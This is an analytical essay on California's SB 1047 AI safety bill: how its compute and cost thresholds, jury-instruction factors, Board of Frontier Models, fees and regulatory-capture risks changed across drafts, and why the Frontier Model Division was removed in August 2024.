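Falling computing prices would have tightened this limit. If the price had halved, no model below 2 × 10^26 operations would have met the cost test, whatever threshold the Division chose. The committee recognized that the legislature might have to act if models of 10^26 operations became both dangerous and cheaper than $100 million. It did not spell out in its analysis that the $100 million minimum already prevented the Division from making the other adjustment the committee had in mind, which was to cover dangerous models in the 10^25 range. For new models, then, the Division could realistically have used its power only to exempt developers.

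The July text, however, set no cost floor for fine-tuning. At 2024 prices, a threshold of 10^22 operations would have made anyone who spent about $10,000 fine-tuning a covered model a "developer", subject to the full set of safety duties, filings and audits. The Division would have had to justify such a low threshold, but the definition allowed it. The $10 million floor added in August ruled it out. That sum bought about 10^25 operations, so GovOps could have lowered the fine-tuning threshold from 3 × 10^25 to about a third of that. Lowering it further would have had little effect, because the cost floor would still have applied.

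The $10 million floor protected small companies but did not address the committee's worry, because GovOps could not have shifted responsibility for cheap but consequential fine-tuning to the people who did it. The August wording may even have accidentally left nobody responsible for some of that fine-tuning. The final text also added the phrase about a cost exceeding $10 million to the definition of a covered model *derivative*, the category for which the original developer was responsible. On one reading, a copy fine-tuned for less than $10 million was neither a covered model nor a derivative. The drafters more likely meant the original developer to remain responsible for any copy that fell short of the covered-model test, but a court would have had to settle the question.

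The bill also listed factors for the rule-writers to consider: the computing used for covered models identified as reasonably likely to cause a critical harm, similar thresholds in federal rules, and the views of academics, industry, government and the open-source community. The evidence would have been lopsided because developers would have filed reports only on covered models. The state would have learned little from those reports about smaller models, the ones that matter in deciding whether to lower a threshold. The April version had also listed models found *not* to have hazardous capabilities, the natural evidence for raising a threshold, but the June draft dropped that factor.

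### Jury instructions

From February, the bill also called for the Division to draft model jury instructions, the standard explanations of the law that judges read to jurors, and submit them to the Judicial Council, which sets policy for California's courts. At first, the instructions were for lawsuits by people injured by a covered model's hazardous capability. The 16 April version changed their subject to violations of the bill's safety duties and made clear that the Judicial Council could reject them.

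In February the Division only had to consider the factors behind the instructions, but by July it had to build them into its proposal. The final text dropped the instructions and put much the same factors into the enforcement section, as considerations for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care.

| Factor | February | 3 July | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality and rigor of the developer's protocol | Yes | Yes | Yes |
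| Whether the developer faithfully followed it | Yes | Only as one of the developer's duties | Yes |
| Whether it was inferior, comparable or superior to other developers' protocols | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How well the developer investigated and documented risks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whether following the protocol fully might have avoided the harm | Yes | No | No |
| The Division's regulations | No | Yes | No |

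The last two versions have nearly identical wording on risk. Both list "investigation, documentation, evaluation, and management", but the July text applied these activities to hazardous capabilities as well as risks, while the final text applied them only to risks of critical harm.

Moving the factors into the bill gave them more authority. The Judicial Council could have declined to adopt the Division's draft, whereas a court would have had to treat the statutory factors as relevant, though not conclusive. But the final text dropped a useful requirement from the July text, that the Division propose how a jury should determine whether one protocol was better than another. Without it, each side would have hired its own experts to argue the question, and the first courts to hear such cases would have had no neutral method to start from.

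### The objection about discretion

The privacy committee acknowledged that its June draft gave the Division a great deal of power over the industry. The Division would choose which developers the bill covered by resetting the thresholds, and it would influence how demanding compliance was by accrediting auditors. Business groups were already uneasy about the office. CalChamber had complained about the breadth of its powers in April, when the bill did not yet let the Division reset the thresholds or require developers to use an accredited auditor.

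The committee replied that the Division's discretion over thresholds was "considerably constrained" because the regulations had to reflect technological developments, scientific literature and widely accepted national and international standards, had to apply to the models posing the greatest risk, and could not change the cost floor. It also put the Division under the Board, whose members would come from several backgrounds, to keep the work fair and open to the public.

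The cost floor is the more convincing constraint. Under wording such as "technological developments", the Division could not have set an arbitrary threshold, but it could have chosen from a wide range of defensible ones, and courts tend to defer to agencies on such technical questions. The floor would have prevented the Division from extending the bill to a new model costing less than $100 million, however serious it considered the risk. The objection was strong for fine-tuning, where the June and July versions had no such floor.

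The audit half of the objection became much weaker in July, when the bill dropped accreditation and left the Division able only to advise on how to audit. Removing the Division in August did little to address what remained of the objection, because GovOps received the power over thresholds and more control over audits than the Division had under the July text. The $10 million floor for fine-tuning is what reduced the discretion, and legislators could have added it while keeping the Division.

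### Which powers the August amendments strengthened

The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported on 16 August that some people thought Wiener's changes weakened the bill while making it more likely to pass the Assembly. "Weakened" is a fair description of the changes to the penalties, but it fits the changes to the rule-writing powers less well.

The final text gave the state more authority over audits, because GovOps's rules would have bound auditors, unlike the guidance in the July version. It also set a stricter schedule, with the threshold regulations, safety guidance and audit rules all due by 1 January 2027 and annually after that. In the July version, only the threshold regulations had a deadline and a yearly cycle; the Division could have issued its safety and audit guidance whenever it was ready and then had to review it every 24 months. The Division also had to aim the thresholds at models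 posing the "greatest" risk of critical harm, which the final text changed to "significant" risk. Models of several sizes can pose a significant risk at once, so GovOps could have defended a low threshold more easily, within the limits set by the cost floors.

It is less certain whether GovOps could have used these powers well. California's formal rulemaking commonly takes many months, so an agency revising two sets of regulations and its guidance every year would have had to start each round soon after finishing the last. The Division would have had specialists for this work and fee revenue to pay them, while GovOps would have had to find the staff and money on top of its other duties.

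The amendments cut some of the Division's writing tasks altogether. The July text required it to describe the kinds of AI incident likely to amount to a state of emergency and the measures the governor could then order, and to appoint a committee to advise the governor on when to declare one. A separate committee on open-source AI would have written guidelines for evaluating models too weak to cause critical harm and advised the legislature on incentives, such as tax credits, for their developers. The final text assigned these tasks to no one. The Attorney General would have received a developer's report of stolen weights or a model acting on its own within 72 hours, but the governor's office would have had no prepared advice on whether the event called for emergency powers.

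## The Board of Frontier Models, funding and independence

As introduced in February, SB 1047 would have put the Frontier Model Division under the head of an existing state department. The June version would have made it answer to an appointed Board. Both versions let the Division charge developers fees, but it could spend the money only if the legislature agreed. The August amendments removed the Division and its fees. They kept the Board, enlarged it from five members to nine, and cut its work to a single task.

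### From the Department of Technology to GovOps

The February bill gave the Division no board. The Division would have been a unit of the Department of Technology, whose director the governor appoints and can dismiss at any time.

The same department was also supposed to set up CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research, and the bill let it accept private donations to do so. The Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis, which CalMatters reprints, quoted a letter warning that the donors would probably be the large technology companies the bill regulated. According to the letter, depending on their money "can implicitly facilitate regulatory capture", meaning that a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. The letter was about CalCompute, but the department would have been asking companies for gifts while one of its units reviewed their safety filings.

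In June the Assembly's privacy committee moved the Division out of the Department of Technology and into its parent agency, GovOps. The committee gave no reason for the move itself. Two weeks later, the Assembly Judiciary Committee's analysis still placed the Division in the Department of Technology in its opening synopsis, but in GovOps further down.

### The five-member Board

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wanted a Board to bring "transparency, accountability, and public participation" to the Division's use of its new powers over thresholds and auditors. It hoped that members from several backgrounds would keep the work "fair and free of bias".

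A board does help with public participation. California's open-meeting law generally requires a board created by statute to announce its meetings, hold them in public and take comments, while the head of an ordinary state office can make most decisions in private.

Under the July text, the Board would have had five members from 1 January 2026. The governor would have appointed three, subject to Senate confirmation, with one each from the open-source community, the AI industry and academia. The Senate Rules Committee and the Speaker of the Assembly would each have appointed one more, and the bill set no qualifications for those two.

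The governor could also appoint an executive officer, again with Senate confirmation, to run the Board's administration and make sure it carried out its responsibilities. The officer served "at the pleasure of the Governor", who could dismiss them at any time. The Board could neither choose nor remove the officer. Since the July text named no separate head for the Division, the executive officer would probably have run it from day to day.

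The bill would have taken effect at the start of 2025, a year before the Board had any members. During that year, only the executive officer would have supervised the Division, if the governor had appointed one. The July text did not specify how long Board members would serve, who could remove them, or whether they could hold shares in the companies the Division oversaw.

### Nine members and new rules on independence

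In June, Wiener promised the privacy committee that he would define the Board's structure and responsibilities in more detail. The August amendments specified the structure. The final text added a second academic seat and three seats for experts in particular dangers.

| Background required | July text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source community | 1 (governor) | 1 (governor) |
| AI industry | 1 (governor) | 1 (governor) |
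| Academia | 1 (governor) | 2, with AI expertise (Speaker) |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | None | 1 (governor) |
| AI safety | None | 1 (governor) |
| Cybersecurity of critical infrastructure | None | 1 (governor) |
| None specified | 2 (Speaker and Senate Rules Committee, one each) | 2 (Senate Rules Committee) |
| Total | 5 | 9 |
| Governor's appointees | 3 of 5 | 5 of 9 |

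The new expert seats covered the harms the bill was meant to prevent. The governor's majority of appointments shrank slightly, and all five of the governor's appointees still needed Senate confirmation.

The final text also added independence rules. Members had to be free of direct or indirect outside influence and could not seek or take instructions from anyone. They could not act in ways or hold jobs incompatible with their duties. Nobody with a "financial interest" in an entity "subject to regulation by the board" could join or stay on the Board. No member could serve more than eight consecutive years.

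Much of this wording closely follows the rules for the board of the California Privacy Protection Agency, which voters created in 2020. Those rules in turn resemble the European Union's requirements for its national data protection authorities. But an EU government can dismiss a member of such an authority only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions of the job. SB 1047's Board members, like the privacy agency's, would have served at the pleasure of whoever appointed them. A governor could not lawfully have told a member how to vote, but could have replaced a member who voted against the governor's wishes. Members could have served for up to eight years, but had no guaranteed term.

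SB 1047 also left out a limit on later jobs that applies to the privacy agency's board. For a year after leaving, members of that board may not work for a business that faced enforcement action under the privacy law during their tenure or in the five years before it. SB 1047's new rules covered only "a member", so they did not apply to the executive officer, who would have had more day-to-day influence than most members. General state ethics law would still have applied to the officer.

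### Who could have filled the industry seat

The Board had to include a member of the AI industry, but no member could have a financial interest in a regulated company. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta would presumably have been ineligible once their company trained a covered model, because a salary is a financial interest in the employer.

Only a limited group of people would have met both requirements. Candidates could have included people at companies that build products on other firms' models, developers whose models were too small for the bill to cover, and retired executives who had sold their shares. Someone from a smaller developer might have had to give up the seat midway if the company trained a larger model. These people would have known the industry, but most would not have recently worked on the models the bill covered. They might also have had interests of their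 own. For example, a startup founder who depended on cheap access to a large developer's model would have had reason to oppose rules that made the model more expensive, even without owning any part of the developer.

It is also unclear which companies the ban covered. Strictly speaking, the Board regulated nobody, since its only power was to approve what GovOps wrote. A court would probably have read the ban to cover any company bound by rules the Board approved, including developers of covered models and their auditors, because otherwise it would have covered no one. Cloud providers were a harder case. Their duties to check customers depended on the thresholds the Board approved, but GovOps wrote no rules for them directly.

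The final text did not define "financial interest" either. California's general conflict-of-interest law disregards investments under $2,000 and holdings in diversified mutual funds. If a court had applied those limits, a professor with an ordinary retirement account could have served. Without them, the ban could have excluded almost anyone whose pension fund owned Alphabet or Microsoft shares. The academic seats might have been hard to fill anyway, since many leading AI researchers consult for the large developers or hold shares from earlier jobs there.

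The July text avoided these difficulties because it had no such ban. A serving executive of a covered developer could have taken the industry seat and helped supervise the office that reviewed the company's certification. The appointing officials could have given the open-source seat to someone from a large company that releases its models for download, such as Meta. The final text was much better on this point, even if its wording needed more work.

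### What the Board could actually supervise

Under the July text, the Board would have had "direct supervision" of the Division, an office with specialist work and its own funds. The Division would have held the developers' protocols, certifications and incident reports, and the Board could have asked its staff about them. It is uncertain how well five people could have supervised the office. The bill did not say whether members would be paid, how often they would meet or who would chair the Board.

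The final text gave the Board one stated power: GovOps's regulations and guidance "shall be approved by the Board of Frontier Models before taking effect". This covered the computing thresholds, auditor rules and safety guidance that GovOps had to issue every year. Calvin describes the Board as remaining "to oversee" GovOps's work on the bill, but the text gave it no other means of doing so, such as the power to order GovOps to start a new rule or rewrite a draft.

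The Board's ability to refuse approval would still have given it some bargaining power. If its weapons expert had thought the safety guidance was weak on biological risks, GovOps would have had good reason to change the guidance before the vote. The Board would have been a useful review panel for documents that GovOps's staff might have lacked the expertise to write well.

The bill mentioned no staff for the Board other than an executive officer, and it gave the Board no budget. Statements of compliance and incident reports would have gone to the Attorney General, and Board members had no special right to see them. They could have read the redacted protocols and audit reports on developers' websites, like anyone else. To decide whether a threshold was too high, they would have depended on GovOps's explanation, public comments and their own knowledge. The Board could have judged whether a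 document was sensible, but it would have had trouble finding out whether the rules were working once they took effect.

The bill set no deadline for the Board to vote and did not say what would happen if the Board refused to approve a rule. California law normally treats a power given to several officials as belonging to a majority of them, so a rule would probably have needed five of the Board's nine votes. The governor would have appointed five members. A governor who disliked the law could have left those seats empty, and the other four members could not have approved anything.

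If the Board had deadlocked over the thresholds, the original figures would probably have stayed in force. The bill's wording was slightly flawed, because it kept the old definition only until GovOps "adopted" a new regulation, while the Board's approval came after adoption. Read literally, the bill would have left no threshold at all if the Board rejected one that GovOps had adopted, but a court would almost certainly have avoided that result. A deadlock over the audit rules or the guidance would have mattered more, because auditors would have had no binding state standard and developers would have had no state guidance to consider.

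The Board was also less independent of GovOps than its description suggests. The bill placed it within GovOps and made it independent "of the Department of Technology", a phrase that dates from June, when the Division had just left the department. By August the department had no part in writing the rules, so independence from it meant little. The governor appoints the secretary who runs GovOps, and would also have appointed the Board's executive officer and most of its members. The Board could have checked the technical quality of GovOps's work, but it would have been poorly placed to resist a governor who wanted weak rules.

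### Fees, the fund and the estimated cost

The July text required the Division to charge fees, including one for submitting a certification, that would cover but not exceed the reasonable cost of running the Board, the Division and their advisory committees. The cap was probably legally necessary too. Under California's constitution, a state charge that exceeds the reasonable cost of regulating the payer can count as a tax, and a new tax needs a two-thirds vote in each house. SB 1047 was moving through the legislature as a majority-vote bill.

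The fees would have gone into a Frontier Model Division Programs Fund within the General Fund, the state's main account. The Division could have spent the money only after the legislature appropriated it, normally in the annual budget, which the governor can reduce line by line. If lawmakers had appropriated less than developers paid, the rest would have stayed in the fund.

The clearest cost estimate comes from the Assembly Appropriations Committee's analysis for its hearing on 7 August, also in CalMatters' reprint. The committee gave these figures, most of them from the agencies concerned, and cited a warning from the Legislative Analyst's Office, the legislature's nonpartisan fiscal adviser, of a state deficit in the tens of billions of dollars:

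| Item | Estimated yearly cost | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Division and Board | $5 million to $10 million | Not given |
| CalCompute, first year | $7.5 million | 2 temporary positions |
| CalCompute, later years | $7.4 million | 16 additional positions |
| Enforcement by the Attorney General | High hundreds of thousands to low millions of dollars | Not given |

The staff numbers are for CalCompute, and GovOps gave none for the Division. The Department of Technology expected its 16 positions to cost $3.7 million a year, or about $230,000 each. At that rate, $5 million to $10 million would pay for roughly 20 to 40 people if all of it went to staff. The real number would have been lower, because the money also had to cover the Board and any outside consultants.

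By comparison, the Department of Justice expected to need about $2 million a year and eight positions under a 2025 draft of SB 53, according to a fiscal analysis from the California Legislature. The *Fiscal Impact Estimate Report* (2026) estimates that a proposed state commission on frontier AI would cost tens of millions of dollars.

The Appropriations Committee charged the Division's whole cost to the General Fund and did not mention the fees, perhaps partly because the Programs Fund was technically inside the General Fund. The omission was also realistic for the early years. No company had yet trained a covered model, so none would have owed a certification fee, and the General Fund would have had to pay for the staff the Division would have needed before the first filing arrived.

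A handful of developers would later have shared the Division's yearly cost. If that cost was $5 million to $10 million and they paid equal fees, five developers would have paid between $1 million and $2 million each, and three would have paid between about $1.7 million and $3.3 million each. The July text did not require equal fees, so the Division might have charged by model or by size instead. Even the highest of these fees is small for a company that had spent more than $100 million on computing for one model, although the company would have owed it every year.

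Fees from large companies would have paid for one of the advisory committees, which was supposed to help open-source developers whose models were too weak to be covered by the bill. The companies, some of which compete with open-source models, might have objected that this work was not a cost of regulating them.

The final text neither allowed GovOps to charge fees nor gave it a fund, so the rules and the Board would have had to compete for money with everything else in the state budget. Penalties that the Attorney General won in court would have gone into a special fund for the Attorney General's enforcement work, not to GovOps.

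### The advisory committees

The amendments dropped two committees, one on emergencies and one on open-source AI. The Division would have appointed both, but the July text did not specify how many members each would have, what expertise members needed or whether they could work for regulated companies. The last omission mattered more for the emergency committee, because it would have advised the governor directly.

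The committee's advice could have been important because California's governor has wide powers in a declared emergency, including the power to commandeer private property. Under the July text, only a court could order a developer to shut down a model, and only after the Attorney General had sued. If stolen or malfunctioning AI had been causing damage within hours, emergency powers might have been faster. The committee could have worked out in advance which events justified using them. Under the July text, the Division's guidance on emergencies would not have limited the governor's authority, so the governor could have ignored it or acted without it.

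The open-source committee would also have advised the Division on future policy and legislation affecting open-source development. Together with a seat on the Board, this would have given open-source developers two formal ways to influence the state. The August amendments kept the Board seat and would have required GovOps to consider open-source developers' views when it wrote regulations.

### The risk of regulatory capture

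The fees probably posed little risk of industry capture, although a regulator may hesitate to anger the companies that fund it. Developers could not have withheld the fees as they could a donation, and paying more would not have bought them anything, because the total could not exceed the Division's costs. The legislature would have decided how much the Division could spend, so a company that wanted to weaken it would have done better to lobby for a smaller appropriation.

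The fees could have given the Division a different incentive, to cover too many developers. It would have set the threshold that determined how many companies were covered, and covering more would have spread its costs across more payers and made a larger budget easier to defend. The $100 million cost floor would have prevented this for new models.

Capture through the thresholds was a more serious danger, because the same floor left the Division able only to exempt new models, as a captured regulator would want to. A Division too close to the largest companies could have raised the threshold and released most of them from the bill with one regulation. The Board was the main protection against this, but it was a weak one in July, when its members could have included employees of those companies. The final text offered better protection, because GovOps would have had to persuade a Board whose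 members had no stake in the companies.

The small number of companies would have made it harder for any regulator to stay independent. The Division would have had regular contact only with these firms and would have learned almost everything it knew about the newest models from them. Each firm had millions of dollars at stake in a threshold or an audit rule, while the public's interest in the same decision was spread across 39 million Californians, few of whom would have followed it. The open meetings and the Division's published summaries would have helped outsiders keep up.

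Hiring experts was the hardest problem, and neither version of the bill solved it. In the Appropriations Committee's analysis, the Department of Technology noted that private employers often pay generative AI specialists two or three times what the state does, before bonuses and shares. The department had budgeted heavily for outside consultants for that reason, and the committee expected GovOps to face the same difficulty. At state salaries, the Division would have lost some of its best people to the companies they had been reviewing, and staff who hoped for such a job might have been reluctant to antagonize those companies. Consultants who also worked for developers would have had a similar conflict, and the bill did not restrict either their outside work or staff moves to developers.

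The July text had one safeguard inside the Division. Employees who saw the Division break the law could report it to the State Auditor, whose office is independent of the governor and the legislature. More importantly, the Attorney General, whom voters elect separately from the governor, would have enforced the bill and would not have needed the Division's approval to sue. Companies that won over the Division could have gained lenient guidance and a high threshold, but the Attorney General could still have sued covered developers.

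Moving the work to GovOps removed the fees and the daily contact with a few companies, but also the one office meant to employ specialists in these models. An agency without specialists tends to rely on the comments it receives, and the best-informed comments would have come from the developers. The Board's two AI academics and its safety expert could have spotted a self-serving proposal, but only if they had time to study it themselves, because the bill gave them no staff for that work.

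## Why the Division was removed in August 2024

The Assembly Appropriations Committee gave no public reasons for removing the Frontier Model Division from SB 1047 on 15 August 2024. Reporters, Wiener and the bill's sponsors suggested several: pressure from the AI industry, the cost of a new office during a budget deficit, the need to win votes, and the view that the state could manage without the office. The most likely explanation is that the AI company Anthropic asked for the removal and proposed much of the replacement, and the deficit gave legislators another reason to agree.

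Most of the bill's opponents objected mainly to holding developers responsible for what others did with their models, and several never mentioned the Division.

### Critics who named the Division

CalChamber complained about the Division's breadth in April. On 8 May, it and nine other business associations, including the Software and Information Industry Association, sent the Senate Appropriations Committee a longer list of objections (SIIA (2024)). They called the Division's remit "ambiguous and ambitious" and predicted that its safety tests would conflict with federal ones. They wanted the standards of NIST and the International Organization for Standardization to override the Division's. They also thought confidential documents would be safer with the developers than in a state office, and they objected to the cost of setting up the Division.

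The worry about confidential documents was reasonable because the July text required developers to hand over complete protocols, and a single break-in at the Division could have exposed every covered developer's testing methods. Even so, the Division was fourth in a list of five "other issues", after long passages about vague standards.

In June a group of mostly free-market think tanks, including the R Street Institute, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and the International Center for Law & Economics (2024), warned Wiener and the legislature in a letter that the Division's fees could drive companies out of California. They also predicted an "adversarial relationship" between the Division and developers. A model was covered only if its training cost more than $100 million, so they argued that the Division would want to look into companies' finances to make sure none was hiding a covered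 model.

The Division might well have had that incentive, but it would have had no power to search a company's books. The bill also priced computing at average cloud rates, so the Division would have needed to know how many operations a company had used rather than what it had paid. The complaint about fees was weak as applied to startups, because a company that trained no covered model would have had no certification to pay for.

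In May, Dean W. Ball of the Mercatus Center, a prominent critic of the bill, warned that the Division would write the jury instructions for developers charged with perjury and could widen its own jurisdiction by changing the thresholds. In the same newsletter post, Hyperdimensional's *California Senate Passes SB 1047*, he said he expected developers to pay for a staff "likely in the dozens".

Ball overstated the first two powers. By then, the jury instructions concerned the bill's safety duties, and the Judicial Council could reject them. The threshold clause he quoted only let the Division issue guidance. But a month later, the Assembly's privacy committee gave the Division power to reset the computing thresholds by regulation. Ball's guess about staffing was reasonable, since the costs the Appropriations Committee later estimated would have covered roughly 20 to 40 people at most.

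Engine (2024), a nonprofit that represents startups, raised the threshold problem again on 6 August, telling Wiener that regulators might lower the threshold to cover more companies, much as the federal income tax spread to more people. This concern was better founded for startups that fine-tune other companies' models than for those that train new ones, because the $100 million floor protected new models.

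Other critics mentioned the Division while objecting to something else. In its letter of opposition (NVCA (2024)), the National Venture Capital Association named the Division as the office that would receive developers' certifications, but objected to the penalties for incorrect ones.

### Members of Congress and open-source developers

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, argued in a letter to Wiener on 7 August that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" and that the bill relied on guidance and tests that did not yet exist (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She did not mention the Division, though the same argument could be made against an office created to write such guidance.

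Wiener's reply did not mention the Division either, so if he had already decided to give it up, he did not offer that to Lofgren as a concession. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) answered on 11 August that NIST had just published a detailed draft on the subject, and that waiting for complete standards would mean never passing a law. He stressed that the bill required no license or advance approval from the government. The committee removed the Division four days later.

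On the day of the removal, Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in the House sent Newsom a letter asking him to veto the bill if it passed. Roll Call (2024) quoted their argument that developers could not "completely control what end users do with their products" and would struggle to certify outcomes. The letter came too late to explain the amendments, and the quoted passage was about developers' duties, not who would receive the certifications.

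Open-source developers had similar priorities. Meta, which releases its Llama models for anyone to download, told members of the Los Angeles Times editorial board in early August that it was worried about open-source innovation. Kevin McKinley, its state policy manager, called SB 1047 "a really hard bill to red line and fix". Removing the Division would not have addressed Meta's concern about open-source innovation, because developers would still have had duties covering models that other people had modified.

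### Anthropic's letter of 23 July

Anthropic, which the bill would have regulated, made the most detailed argument for abolishing the Division. It wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, and offered to support the bill if she and Wiener accepted its changes. KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote* reports that Anthropic was the first major generative AI developer to say publicly that it was willing to work with Wiener on the bill.

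Anthropic (2024) shared the bill's premise that AI systems would become capable of catastrophic harm in the near future and that companies had too little incentive to prevent it. It wanted developers to have a safety protocol, be honest about it, and have a reason to make it work. It called these aims the bill's "safety core" and thought the Division was not part of it.

Anthropic's case against the Division drew on its experience with its own safety policy, which was less than a year old and, by its account, the first in the industry. Its leaders, including the chief executive, had spent months drafting the policy, but applying it to one product launch still exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic concluded that companies needed room to experiment and that state agencies might be wrong about what prevents a catastrophe. Under the bill, a developer could face large penalties for falling short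 of the agencies' standards before anyone had been hurt.

Anthropic then argued that enforcing standards before harm occurs requires a new agency to define them. It said the Division would have a "broad yet vague" mandate and no firsthand experience of developing frontier models. With so much latitude, Anthropic argued, the Division could harm startups and independent developers as well as the largest companies, depending on its "opinions or political agenda".

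The weakest part of this argument was the claim that pre-harm enforcement required the Division. The Attorney General would have brought the cases, and a court could have judged a protocol without it. By July, developers only had to consider the Division's guidance. The point about latitude applied better to the Division's power over thresholds. The point about experience was hard to dispute, since an office paying state salaries would have struggled to hire people who had trained such models.

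The field's immaturity can also be a reason to create an office early. Someone in government has to learn the subject before the state can write good rules, and reading every company's protocol would have helped the Division's staff learn it faster. Anthropic said in August that prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years. The Division's first threshold regulations were due in January 2027, about two and a half years after the July letter.

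### Liability after harm instead of rules before it

Anthropic proposed replacing the Division's role with what it called deterrence. Companies would have to publish a safety protocol, but the state would not decide what went into it. Before any harm occurred, the state would mainly check that companies had a protocol, followed it and told the truth about it. If weaknesses in a company's protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability, even for an attack carried out by someone else.

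Anthropic compared this with the position of a laptop maker, which no court would blame if a terrorist used one of its machines to plan an attack. The maker cannot realistically prevent that use, but a developer can train an AI model to refuse to help. Anthropic therefore thought the developer should have a duty to investigate dangerous uses and take reasonable steps against them.

Suppose a criminal group uses a model to shut down a power grid and causes $2 billion of damage. The developer had skipped a test that all its competitors ran and that would have revealed the danger. Under Anthropic's proposal, skipping the test would make the developer more likely to be liable for part of the damage. Under the July text, the Attorney General could have sued over the inadequate protocol before the attack if someone had noticed the gap.

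The proposal had advantages. Developers know their models better than any agency would, and they could change their precautions as soon as they learned something new. A court ruling after a disaster would have facts to work with, while a regulator has to guess which precautions will matter. Anthropic added that the approach might appeal to honest skeptics, who could decline to guard against risks they did not believe in, at their own peril.

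However, a skeptical developer that skips a precaution also endangers the public, and a company cannot pay more than it has. A developer with $10 billion in assets that helped cause a $200 billion disaster could cover at most 5 percent of the damage. Its incentive to prevent disasters would therefore be weakest for the largest ones, which were the main reason for the bill. Compulsory insurance could reduce this problem. Anthropic did not ask for insurance regulation in July but mentioned it as an option in August.

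### What Anthropic asked for and what it got

Anthropic promised its support only if legislators made all its changes. They made some, modified others and rejected the rest:

| Anthropic's request in July | Result in August |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Division | Accepted |
| Give GovOps the power to raise the covered-model threshold | Modified: GovOps could reset the computing thresholds in either direction, and also took over safety guidance and audit rules |
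| Publish a redacted protocol instead of filing documents with the Division | Largely accepted, but developers also had to send filings to the Attorney General |
| Limit pre-harm enforcement to protocol failures, false statements and imminent catastrophe | Partly accepted: penalties required harm or imminent risk, but injunctions could cover the whole bill |
| Make the quality of the protocol a factor in judging reasonable care | Accepted |
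| Remove references to perjury | Accepted |
| Remove the rules on uniform pricing for computing and AI models | Accepted |
| Treat fine-tuning as creating a new model only above $10 million or 10 percent of the original cost, whichever is greater | Partly accepted: a $10 million floor, alongside the computing threshold |
| Replace deletion of a model with secure storage | Modified: the bill no longer named deletion as a remedy |
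| Remove customer checks by cloud companies | Rejected |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | Rejected: 72 hours |
| Narrow whistleblower protection to false statements and breaches of the protocol | Mostly rejected, with lighter duties for contractors |
| Drop the catch-all category of critical harm | Rejected |

The fine-tuning compromise was less generous than it looks. For an original model that cost $1 billion, Anthropic's formula would have set the threshold at $100 million, ten times the $10 million floor in the final text.

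Anthropic had wanted GovOps only to narrow the bill's scope as the state learned more about risk. Instead, GovOps received the Division's main writing duties and more power over auditors than the Division would have had.

On 21 August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill was now "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". Anthropic (2024) thought the new version's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but was not certain. It praised the requirement to publish protocols and the link between a protocol's quality and liability, and said a company like itself could manage the compliance burden.

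Anthropic's first remaining concern was that the bill might still allow enforcement before any harm occurred, through GovOps and the auditors. Auditors had to follow GovOps's regulations and check compliance with the whole bill, including the duty of reasonable care, so an official could influence what counted as reasonable care by telling auditors how to assess it. Anthropic did not expect this to happen but found the wording ambiguous. It also worried that the Attorney General could seek injunctions before any harm occurred.

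Calvin, whose organization co-sponsored the bill, discussed audits with Labenz in the podcast *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*, recorded shortly before the final votes. He said GovOps's rules were meant to cover how to conduct a fair audit, not how to build a safe model. The final text mostly supports him, although a rule on the "effectiveness" of audits could still have drawn GovOps into the substance of what auditors tested.

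### The reasons given by the bill's supporters

Calvin's written summary of the amendments attributed the removal to stakeholders who worried about "excessive institutional overhead", but critics who discussed the Division in detail worried mostly about its discretion over which standards to favor, which companies to cover and how to use what it learned. The business coalition also objected to the cost, but Anthropic's letter did not mention the expense of running an office. Moving the Division's main powers to GovOps removed the overhead but left much of the discretion in place.

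Wiener's press release on the amendments gave another reason, saying that enforcement "was always done through the AG's office" and that removing the Division would streamline the regulatory structure without much effect on the state's ability to hold bad actors accountable. The Attorney General was indeed the enforcer, but that was already true in February, when Wiener proposed the Division, so it cannot explain why he changed his mind in August. The press release also didn't mention the work the Division would have done before any lawsuit, such as reading certifications and reporting on them.

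Wiener, who chaired the Senate Budget Committee, told KQED that he had made the changes largely to improve the bill's chances with lawmakers and Newsom, given the state's budget deficit. He was referring to all the amendments, not only the Division's removal, and added that he would not accept changes that made the bill weak.

In a statement quoted in Pluribus News' *AI ‘doomsday’ bill survives crucial Calif. test*, he also said he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" from Anthropic, though not all that the company had requested.

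### How well each explanation fits

If industry pressure led to the Division's removal, the evidence points mainly to Anthropic. Business groups had attacked the Division by name in April and May, but the privacy committee responded in June by giving it more power. Anthropic wrote its letter on 23 July, and the Division was removed 23 days later. The replacement also resembled Anthropic's plan, with GovOps handling the threshold and published protocols replacing private filings. On Labenz's podcast, Calvin listed the Division's removal first among the notable changes that came out of the talks.

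The timing is not conclusive, because a major amendment in the Appropriations Committee would probably have come on 15 August whoever had asked for it. Unlike other opponents, Anthropic had also offered to support the bill if its terms were met. It never formally gave that support, but the prospect of backing from a leading AI company would have been useful to a senator trying to show that the industry could accept his bill.

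Cost is a plausible second reason. The Appropriations Committee had estimated that the Division and the Board would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. For comparison, the chair of the corresponding Senate committee said on 12 August that bills costing the General Fund more than $100,000 or $150,000 go onto its suspense file, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2024). The low end of the estimate is more than 30 times the higher threshold. Pluribus News also noted that removing the Division would probably make the bill cheaper.

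But the Senate committee had approved the Division 5 to 0 in May, when the deficit was already a problem. The August amendments gave GovOps much of the Division's work and abolished the fees that were eventually supposed to pay for it. A committee that wanted only to save money could have cut more of the duties or kept a fee to fund them. Cost also cannot explain other changes in the same package, such as the removal of the perjury clause.

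Wiener's own statements support the explanation that the Division was removed to secure votes, but the vote totals are weak evidence for it. SB 1047 passed the Assembly with 48 votes and needed 41, so losing eight supporters would have defeated it. Keeping the Division might have lost that many, especially among members worried about spending. In the Senate, however, the version without the Division drew more opposition than the version with it. Removing the Division may have limited the losses, but other criticism of the bill had grown so much by August that the effect of the removal cannot be isolated.

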